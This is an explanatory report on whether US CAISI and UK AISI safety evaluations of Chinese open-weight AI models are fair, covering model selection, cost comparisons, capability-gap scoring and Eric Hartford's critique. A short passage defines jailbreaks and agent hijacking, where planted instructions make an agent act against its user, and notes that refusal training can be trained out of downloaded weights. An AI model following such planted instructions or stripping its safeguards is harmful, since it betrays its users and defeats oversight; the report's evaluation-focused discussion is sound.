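# Are government safety evaluations of open-weight AI models fair to open-source developers?

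## Open-weight models, the government bodies that test them, and the complaint of unfairness

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Since September 2025, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have published evaluations of such models. The evaluations measure how capable the models are, how readily they help with harmful requests and, increasingly, how well they can break into computer networks. Most of the models the two bodies have singled out come from Chinese companies. Some open-source developers object that the reports overstate the risks, compare unlike things and serve American industrial policy. Others argue that open-weight models carry dangers that closed models do not, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall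 a release.

### What changes when the weights are public

A language model converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Training, which is expensive, sets the weights, and they largely determine how the model behaves, including whether it refuses certain requests. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, refers to billions of weights, but the largest models now have more. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, lists 2.8 trillion. At eight bits per weight, that is roughly 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most people who want a model of this size will probably rent it from a hosting company.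 Much smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to those servers through an app or a programming interface (API). This lets the developer add system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, and account bans. The developer can also repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, or switch the model off. In June 2026, Martin reports, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. Such an order can work because Anthropic controls who can use the model, but it could not block access to the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

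Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, so they remain in a downloaded model, but anyone who has the weights can train them out. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible with access to the weights". A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add its own filters and monitoring, but it has no control over people who run private copies.

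UK AISI lists the benefits of this same openness before its risks. An organisation can host the model privately and send no data back to the developer. It can adapt the model to a narrow task and pay only for computing. It can also rely on the model staying the same, since no provider can change or retire its copy. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, also needs the weights. The testers therefore agree that open weights are valuable, but disagree with some of their critics about how dangerous they are.

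Developers often call all of these models "open source". Strictly, an open-source model comes with the code and the information about its training data that another team would need to study and rebuild it. A developer can publish weights without providing these, and the licence may not meet the open-source standard either. Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, named after the model. The distinction affects what an outsider can check. A user with the weights and a network monitor can see whether a model running on a local machine sends anything out, but it is much harder to find out what the developer trained it on and why it answers as it does.

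### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its original task was to define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*. NIST says the institute's early work included draft guidelines and a joint test with its British counterpart of a model that had not yet been released.

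In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. NIST (2025) announced that the centre would stay inside the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy, noted that Commerce had also adjusted the centre's priorities. Opinions differed on how much had changed. MacKenzie's statement for an advocacy group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

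President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to research frontier models from the People's Republic of China and publish what it finds, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre must also track the adoption of foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

The centre's name changed again in late 2026. At the end of September, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the federal government had adopted the term by mid-November, though some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),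 and its newest documents use "SI" instead of "AI". It published its evaluations of Chinese models up to September 2026 under the name CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mandate, which treats American and "adversary" systems differently. The centre assesses the capabilities of both, makes voluntary agreements with private developers, and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But the mandate to look for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" covers only adversaries' systems. The centre must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help to secure American dominance of international standards. A body that measures Chinese models therefore also has the job of promoting American ones.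 This explains why some critics begin from distrust, though it does not make any particular measurement wrong.

UK AISI similarly changed its name, from Safety Institute to Security Institute. It has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023 and publishes tests of both open and closed models. It reported on two new OpenAI models a week before its December 2026 report on Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its public work on open-weight models, AISI mainly studies how long they take to catch up with the best closed models. It treats that interval as time for network defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. National competition, which is written into the American mandate, plays little part in that reasoning.

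### The published evaluations

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It ran three models from DeepSeek and four American models through 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and also examined cost, security, political content and adoption. In December it published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI. The following spring, CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro for capability and cost.

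July 2026 was the busiest month for these assessments. CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and UK AISI released a comparison of open and closed models. The two bodies' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then appeared four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for publishing the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) date the American assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, to 17 September. They write for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The most recent assessment is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

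| Date | Model | Tester and scope |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI (NIST): capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, Chinese Communist Party narratives, adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI: capability, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI: capability in five domains, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI: capability, safeguards, security |
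| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI: hacking |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI: hacking, preliminary |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | CAISI (Fasano and colleagues): hacking |
| 8 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI: hacking in simulated networks |

The table mentions two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually entered by the user, that is written to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Agent hijacking targets a model working as an agent, which carries out tasks such as reading email or running programs. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that it acts against its own user.

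The subject matter has narrowed over time. The first report, from September 2025, covered hacking ability, price, popularity and political bias. Half of the entries deal with hacking alone, and those all date from July 2026 or later. The best-known statement of the complaint concerns the first report, so its criticisms may not apply to the later ones.

### Hartford's complaint

Eric Hartford replied to the 2025 evaluation with *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay on his own website. He makes "uncensored" models, which rarely or never refuse requests, and the best known is Dolphin. He therefore has both expert knowledge of open models and a stake in how governments see them. He says he believes in user freedom and that users are responsible for what they do with such tools. He presents his conclusions about NIST's motives as his own opinion.

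His thesis is that the evaluation is "a political hit piece disguised as science". On his account DeepSeek gave the world strong models, together with papers on how it built them, and the US government answered with a security scare meant to protect American companies that sell access to closed models. He brings these charges:

- NIST offers no evidence that DeepSeek's weights contain backdoors, spyware or other malicious code, yet the report set off claims online that the weights are compromised. Anyone can run the model locally, he writes, and watch the network traffic to see that nothing leaves the machine.
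- NIST blurred three ways of using the same model. A person who uses DeepSeek's own app or API sends prompts to servers in China. A person who runs the weights on local hardware sends prompts to nobody. With a third-party host, privacy depends on that host. NIST counted downloads of the weights while it warned about national security.
- The testers left out other open models, such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and early American models such as GPT-3. Had they included them, he argues, the weakness against jailbreaks would have looked like a general feature of open models and of modest spending on safety training. He adds that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is also very easy to jailbreak.
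- They counted Chinese bias as a security risk and did not test American models for American bias. A model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese censorship law will reflect Chinese views, which he does not regard as a vulnerability.
- CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce, and NIST gave no method for its claim about cost.
- Closed American services receive their users' data as a matter of course, so a warning about privacy that falls on downloadable weights has the matter backwards.
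- The motive was commercial and strategic. He points to the commission under the AI Action Plan and to the Commerce Secretary's statement on the results, and concludes that the report is industrial policy.

Hartford also grants some of the concerns. He writes that sending sensitive data to DeepSeek's hosted service is a real problem, as it would be with any foreign cloud provider. He says builders of commercial products should test every model for jailbreaks and not rely on its trained refusals alone, and he recommends adding a second "guard" model that screens prompts and answers. He sees nothing inherently wrong with a government promoting its own industry, as long as it says so. To illustrate the double standard he sees, he asks readers to imagine that China had published a report calling Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, a surveillance tool because people could jailbreak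 it. He thinks Americans would have called that protectionism.

### Four questions inside the word "fair"

Some of these charges concern the tests, and others concern how officials and readers interpreted the results. Evidence that settles one kind of charge may have no bearing on the other. One finding, that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than the American models tested alongside them, helps show what "unfair" could mean.

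The complaint of unfairness could mean that the testers compared models with different kinds of protection. An open-weight model running on a tester's own machine has only the protections in its weights, while a closed model may also have filters around it that stay on during the test. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing between two products wants to know how each behaves as delivered. Somebody who wants to know whether DeepSeek trained its model carelessly needs both models tested without outside filters, and would also want other open models in the comparison. Hartford's charge about Llama and Mistral is a complaint of this kind.

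A well-matched comparison can still be inaccurate. The jailbreak prompts may suit one model better than another, or the graders may count a vague and useless answer as dangerous help. Results in tests of ability depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and budget an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. Such errors do not always count against open models in the way critics fear. UK AISI says its set-up probably slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune the tests to them. An underestimate hurts a developer who wants a high score but helps one who worries about alarm over hacking. Outsiders cannot check the accuracy of private benchmarks, although secrecy also keeps developers from training on the answers.

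Even if the comparison was sound and the count correct, the wording could still mislead readers. Calling a model "a security risk" because it complied with more harmful requests under a particular attack adds a claim about who would suffer harm and how. A reader who has never run a model may take it to mean that the file contains spyware. Much of Hartford's essay is about this step from the test result to the claim of risk. He accepts that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and sometimes echoed Chinese government views, but says that these findings do not amount to what the public heard.

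Finally, a policy can be out of proportion to the danger even when the results behind it are accurate and carefully worded. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A model that every jailbreak works on adds little risk if it contains no dangerous knowledge, or if equally capable models are already free to download. The same weakness matters a great deal if the model can attack company networks and nothing comparable is available.

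The answers also depend on whom the evaluations should be fair to. Hartford argues that weak refusals are typical of open models, not particular to DeepSeek. If he is right, the 2025 evaluation was hard on DeepSeek, but its finding applies to open-weight models in general, including American ones and his own. Defending one Chinese company can therefore strengthen the case for caution about all open-weight models. A government that wants to keep Chinese models out of its offices needs evidence about those models and their makers, but to restrict the publication of weights it would need evidence that openness itself adds to the danger, whoever the developer is.

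## Which models are tested and what they are compared with

An evaluator's choice of which model to test and which models to compare it with can determine much of the verdict. The same downloadable Chinese model can look weak next to the best closed American model and strong next to a downloadable American one, even when every score is correct.

### How a model becomes the subject of a report

According to NIST's list of the American centre's posts, every report on a particular model since September 2025 has been about a Chinese one. American models appear in these reports only for comparison. The centre focuses on Chinese models because the AI Action Plan asked it to evaluate them.

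UK AISI, by contrast, picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its July 2026 comparison because each was a contender for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. This rule doesn't consider nationality, so an American open-weight model that took the lead would also qualify.

CAISI would probably have tested much the same models if it had followed the British rule. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model had advanced the open-weight frontier. The results support this, since Kimi outscored gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of eight benchmarks.

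Ability is a good reason to select a model for measuring how far the technology has come, but a weaker one for assessing the risks American users run, which depend on which models people use. According to the same report, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own first month. CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking its own report and used gpt-oss as a point of comparison. An agency concerned with what American companies are running would have had good reason to give each model its own report.

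### What the testing agreements give

The largest American developers work with the centre on different terms. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it preview "major new models" before release and keep its access afterwards, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, planned to give both companies feedback on making the models safer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the two older agreements continue under revised terms.

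Developers often give testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets the testers see what the models can do without those restrictions. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. In return, the developers receive information they can use to improve their products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the purpose of such collaboration as protecting the private sector from security risks, including malicious hackers.

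NIST reported that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of this kind, some of them on unreleased models. The centre has published about half a dozen reports on Chinese models. So most of what it knows about American models stays between the government and the developer, who can fix a weakness before customers or rivals hear of it, while it discloses weaknesses in Chinese models to everyone at once.

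The agreements may be less generous than this suggests. In its announcement, NIST promises information-sharing but does not offer the companies a right to approve or correct what the centre publishes. The public reports also name American closed models and give their scores, which are not always the highest.

### What an open-weight developer can get

NIST's stated mandate does not restrict the agreements to closed models, and OpenAI, one of the five partners, has published open weights. But all five are large companies that sell access to closed models, and NIST has announced no such agreement with a company that mainly publishes weights.

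CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what happens to a developer outside the group. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It finished the assessment on 8 July, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. Nine days would have been long enough to send Z.ai a draft, but the assessment lists only two sources, CAISI's own tests and Z.ai's published results. It doesn't mention any advance notice to the company or any reply, though someone may have contacted Z.ai privately.

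Although Z.ai is absent from the evaluation, CAISI treats it carefully and includes its perspective indirectly. CAISI quotes the company's claim about its model's coding ability and comments on it. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings and used the prompt Z.ai supplies for mathematics questions, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model properly. This care helps less with safeguards and security, where Z.ai had published no results to compare with CAISI's.

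Corrections are hard to trace. According to the update dates on its web pages, NIST changed its September 2025 DeepSeek announcement that November and its Kimi K3 page about three weeks after publishing it, without noting on either page what changed or who asked for the change. A dated note for each correction would show whether developers can get mistakes fixed.

The Kimi K3 assessment came closest to an early test of an open-weight model. Moonshot AI opened the model to users on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their findings a week later, before the weights were due. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and they do not mention any private feedback before publication. Still, the timing shows that testers can examine a model between its launch as a service and the release of its weights.

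That interval matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Open-weight developers therefore benefit most from private feedback before release, but they have no announced way to get it. This is unfair to American open-weight companies, and would be even if every published test were flawless. The case is less clear for Chinese companies, since a government can hardly be expected to give confidential advice to firms it regards as belonging to an adversary.

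In early 2026 NIST looked for outside companies, rather than the models' developers, to host open-weight models for testing. It published a "sources sought" notice, which asks companies what they could supply before the government decides how to buy it. Hansen, a reporter for the government technology outlet MeriTalk, quotes the reason given: "CAISI requires access to open-weight AI model hosting and inference services". Inference means running a trained model. The hosts would have to put newly released models online quickly, show that they ran them accurately, and keep none of the test data. CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) adds that NIST wanted a broad library of models. Replies were due by 10 March, and a contract could follow later in the year.

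Such a hosting service would let CAISI test more open-weight models, and test them sooner, without asking anyone's permission. A broad library could include American models, so a lack of hosting would not have to keep them out of future reports. But the hosts would work for CAISI, and the notice gives developers no way to submit a model or hear about a problem.

A separate White House framework excludes open models. On 4 August 2026 officials showed AI companies this voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, without defining the last two terms. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Developers can hand over a covered model for up to 30 days before launch, according to *Washington is keeping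 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the document, so uninvited companies had to rely on leaks.

Open-weight developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Some people told Nolan that it would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

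The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends treating open and closed models differently. It argues that the two have different lifecycles and security properties, so a single checkpoint for both would produce paperwork without equal protection. The two do differ in these ways, but that supports a checkpoint designed for open weights at least as well as it supports having none, because nobody can act on a finding after the weights are released. A voluntary review that any developer could request would also address the worry about "government-approved" rivals.

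### Hartford's charge about missing open models

NIST lists gpt-oss, an open-weight model, among the American models in the 2025 study, so Hartford's claim that the testers "didn't compare to other open models" is wrong as worded. He is right that Llama, Mistral and Falcon were missing, and one American open-weight model is a weak basis for judging open-weight models in general.

The scores that CAISI published in December 2025 show that how well a DeepSeek model appears to do depends heavily on the model it is compared with. DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models in the first study, scores below GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks, but above Anthropic's Opus 4 on three and above gpt-oss on six. One of those six tests the repair of real software, and DeepSeek V3.1 solves 54.8% of its problems while gpt-oss solves 42.6%. DeepSeek V3.1 scores below gpt-oss only on the two hacking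 benchmarks, by 36.7 to 42.2 and by 40.0 to 49.5.

Each of these comparisons is reasonable for a different purpose. An official who wants to know which country leads should compare the best models on each side, as NIST did when it announced that DeepSeek lagged behind. But a company that needs to run a model on its own machines cannot use GPT-5. DeepSeek V3.1 was generally the stronger of the two open-weight models, except at hacking, so NIST's headline would have misled that company.

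Hartford's complaint applies more strongly to the later reports than to the one he criticized. In spring 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, all closed models. The main results in the GLM-5.2 assessment compare it with three closed American models and one other Chinese open-weight model. The tests of safeguards and security also compare closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic with open-weight models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

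That line-up cannot separate the effects of nationality and openness. Every American model is closed and every Chinese model is open, so a difference in refusals could come from the developer's country, from the lack of filters around a downloaded model, or from how much each company spent on safety training. The only exception in the 2025 study was gpt-oss, which is American and open-weight. Testing an American open-weight model in the same way would show how much of the difference remains when both models are open. Testing a closed Chinese model would show how much remains when both are closed.

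CAISI may have had a good reason for dropping gpt-oss. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it aimed to compare GLM-5.2 with the most advanced systems of each country, and gpt-oss, which already trailed Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, was no longer a serious candidate by mid-2026. That justifies leaving gpt-oss out of a chart of the most capable models, but a comparator for the safeguard tests only needs to be American and downloadable.

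Hartford also wanted the comparison to include early American models such as GPT-3, which would have shown whether DeepSeek's weaknesses were typical of a young developer. That is of historical interest, but a company choosing a model in 2025 would not have picked GPT-3, so leaving out these older models does little harm to the findings.

### How the comparator changes the cost

Comparing costs takes more than looking up developers' published prices. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". By May 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek's newest model cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests. Prices and models had changed in between, but the result also depends heavily on which American model the evaluators choose and what they count as a cost.

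The 2025 claim is based on one American model, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. NIST's announcement does not name the American model or explain the calculation. Hartford complained about the missing method, with some justification, but he took the claim to be about the price per token. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them by the million. NIST's figure is the cost of reaching a given level of performance. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it writes a lot before answering.

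CAISI explained its method in the report on V4 Pro. It began with a filter, discarding American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. Its overall capability score, 749 against V4 Pro's 800, made it a reasonable match. CAISI then worked out what each model had spent on each task, using these prices per million tokens:

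| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Cached input is text that the model has already processed and can reuse at a lower price. The cost of a task is the sum of the three kinds of token, each multiplied by its price. Neither model has the lower price for all three, so which one is cheaper depends on the task. If both models read a question of 1,000 tokens and write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, V4 Pro costs about 7.1 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 9.1 cents. If they instead read a new document of 100,000 tokens and write a summary of 2,000, V4 Pro costs about 18 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 8. In practice the two models also write different amounts for the same task. On output alone, V4 Pro stops being cheaper once it writes about 29% more tokens than GPT-5.4 mini.

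Measured this way, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison excludes two of CAISI's nine benchmarks. One gives partial credit, which the cost method could not yet handle, and the GPT-5.4 mini run on the other had technical problems.

CAISI's cost comparison counted only the tasks that both models solved. This ensures that the money bought the same result, and it prevents a model from looking cheap because it gives up quickly. But customers also pay for failed attempts, so a model that runs up large costs on problems it never solves will look cheaper in this comparison than it is to use. On the hacking benchmark, each model solved about 32% of the challenges, so the comparison left out at least two-thirds of them.

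The filter has a larger effect. CAISI excluded every American model whose tokens cost much more than V4 Pro's, which ensured that V4 Pro was compared with the cheapest credible competitor. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether an American model can do the same work for the same money. But the comparison could hardly have shown a large saving from using DeepSeek, whatever the prices of the leading American models. The filter is also based only on the price per token, so it can exclude a model that costs more per token but uses far fewer tokens.

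UK AISI got a very different figure by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model of similar hacking ability and counting only tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 98% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at $12.50. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, about 60% less than Opus 4.6 at $15.17.

The $12.50 figure probably overstates the price gap between American and Chinese models. Opus 4.5 was a leading model in November 2025, and by the following spring a buyer could get similar ability from smaller American models. GPT-5.4 mini matched V4 Pro on CAISI's own hacking benchmark. The two bodies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that V4 Pro was far cheaper than an American flagship and, on most kinds of work, only moderately cheaper than a small American model.

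AISI also priced full attempts to break into a simulated company network, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. An attempt cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far into the network as Opus 4.5, so their costs can be compared fairly. V4 Pro cost the least, but it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model.

Figures like these go out of date within months. By the start of August, DeepSeek was charging about 28 cents for the same amount of output from its newer V4 Flash model that cost $25 from Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). These are prices per token, so they don't account for how many tokens each model needs to finish a task. In the same week, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, three weeks after launch. CAISI's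 assessment of GLM-5.2, published during this price war, contains no cost comparison.

CAISI's findings on cost have been both favourable and unfavourable to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In May 2026 CAISI wrote in a heading that DeepSeek's V4 "costs less than other models of similar capability", although it had compared V4's cost with that of only one other model. Its 2025 heading also generalised from a single comparison, but to DeepSeek's disadvantage.

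Both bodies used the developers' advertised prices, but users of open-weight models, unlike users of closed ones, can choose where to run them. DeepSeek's price applies only to DeepSeek's own service. An American company that avoids that service for privacy reasons would pay to rent the model from another host or run it on its own hardware. AISI did not use the developers' own services for its tests either, and it cautions that real costs may differ from its figures.

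## How the capability gap is measured

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the month before, trailed the best American models by about eight months. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own published results as implying a lag of only about two months. Both numbers are estimates of the capability gap, the time between the release of a leading closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar ability. To estimate the gap, an evaluator has to choose the tests, combine the results into one score and match that score to a date, and each of these choices can change the estimate by months.

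### From test answers to a rating

CAISI combined the results by adapting item response theory (IRT), a method for scoring exams. An exam board cannot directly compare the percentage scores of students who took different exams, because one exam may be harder than another. IRT uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions.

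It uses the simplest version of the theory. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. The table for the V4 Pro report covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, but CAISI lists no V4 Pro score for seven of those benchmarks.

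CAISI rates the models' abilities on a scale like the Elo scale in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance means odds of 9. The ratings are 800 for V4 Pro, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5.

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6's 199-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, which gives it a 76% chance. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, which gives it a 93% chance. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, the same leads give the other two models 97% and 99% chances, so a large difference in rating can produce only a small difference in scores on an easy test.

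To convert the ratings into a gap in months, CAISI matched V4 Pro to an older American model at the same level, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It also drew a line through the ratings of each country's successive leading models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

If GPT-5 is rated about 800 on this scale, the best American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months before GPT-5.5 came out, or about 54 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's rating a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that rate. But that margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, and a different set could change the rating by much more.

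The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. This fits V4 Pro badly, because its rating implies that GPT-5.5 has 14 times its odds of success on any task, yet the two models score about the same in mathematics. Another weakness is that CAISI had only 35 models, whereas exam boards fit these formulas to large numbers of students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for.

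### Where the eight months come from

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The access column below follows CAISI's own descriptions from May and July 2026.

| Domain and benchmark | Task | Access | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
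| Software: PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science: FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level problems | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning problems | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition problems | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
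| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | School competition problems | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | School competition problems | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro scores higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, yet its rating is 199 points lower. It comes within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and falls 33 to 39 points behind on the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2). In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the AI newsletter Interconnects, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute V4 Pro's low rating to these three benchmarks.

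The weighting increases the influence of CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight and divided a domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Cyber and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark for V4 Pro, so on these nine tests CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth of the total. PortBench would count for a tenth, which brings the three to half the total, while each mathematics test would count for a fifteenth. These shares are approximate because CAISI does not explain how the weights work when a model has skipped some of the older benchmarks in a domain.

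CAISI's earlier results suggest the same thing. Its V4 Pro report gives no benchmark scores for GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro supposedly matches, but its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking does, and four benchmarks appear in both reports. V4 Pro scores higher than GPT-5 on all four, by 74% to 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA, 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% to 92% on SMT. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, which would make the comparison rough. Still, if V4 Pro only ties with GPT-5 overall, GPT-5 must have done better on other benchmarks, most likely the three where V4 Pro is weak.

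The three benchmarks are still a defensible choice, because the mathematics tests can no longer separate strong models. OTIS-AIME has 30 questions, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one question. An evaluator who dropped every test with a large gap would be left mostly with tests that all good models pass. But this defence does not apply to SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, which still leave room for improvement and on which V4 Pro comes close to GPT-5.5. V4 Pro seems to be near the front in some kinds of work and well behind in others, and the "eight months" figure averages over these differences.

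CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond. It then used IRT to impute the full score, predicting from the estimated difficulty of the remaining puzzles how many V4 Pro would have solved. This is an ordinary use of IRT, but CAISI does not state how many puzzles V4 Pro attempted, even though its cyber result depends entirely on those attempts.

Brand and Lambert also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. This probably matters less, because CAISI used the same scoring for every model. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* (2026), by Ihle and colleagues, listed official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI scored both about six points lower, so its method didn't inflate the American models' scores.

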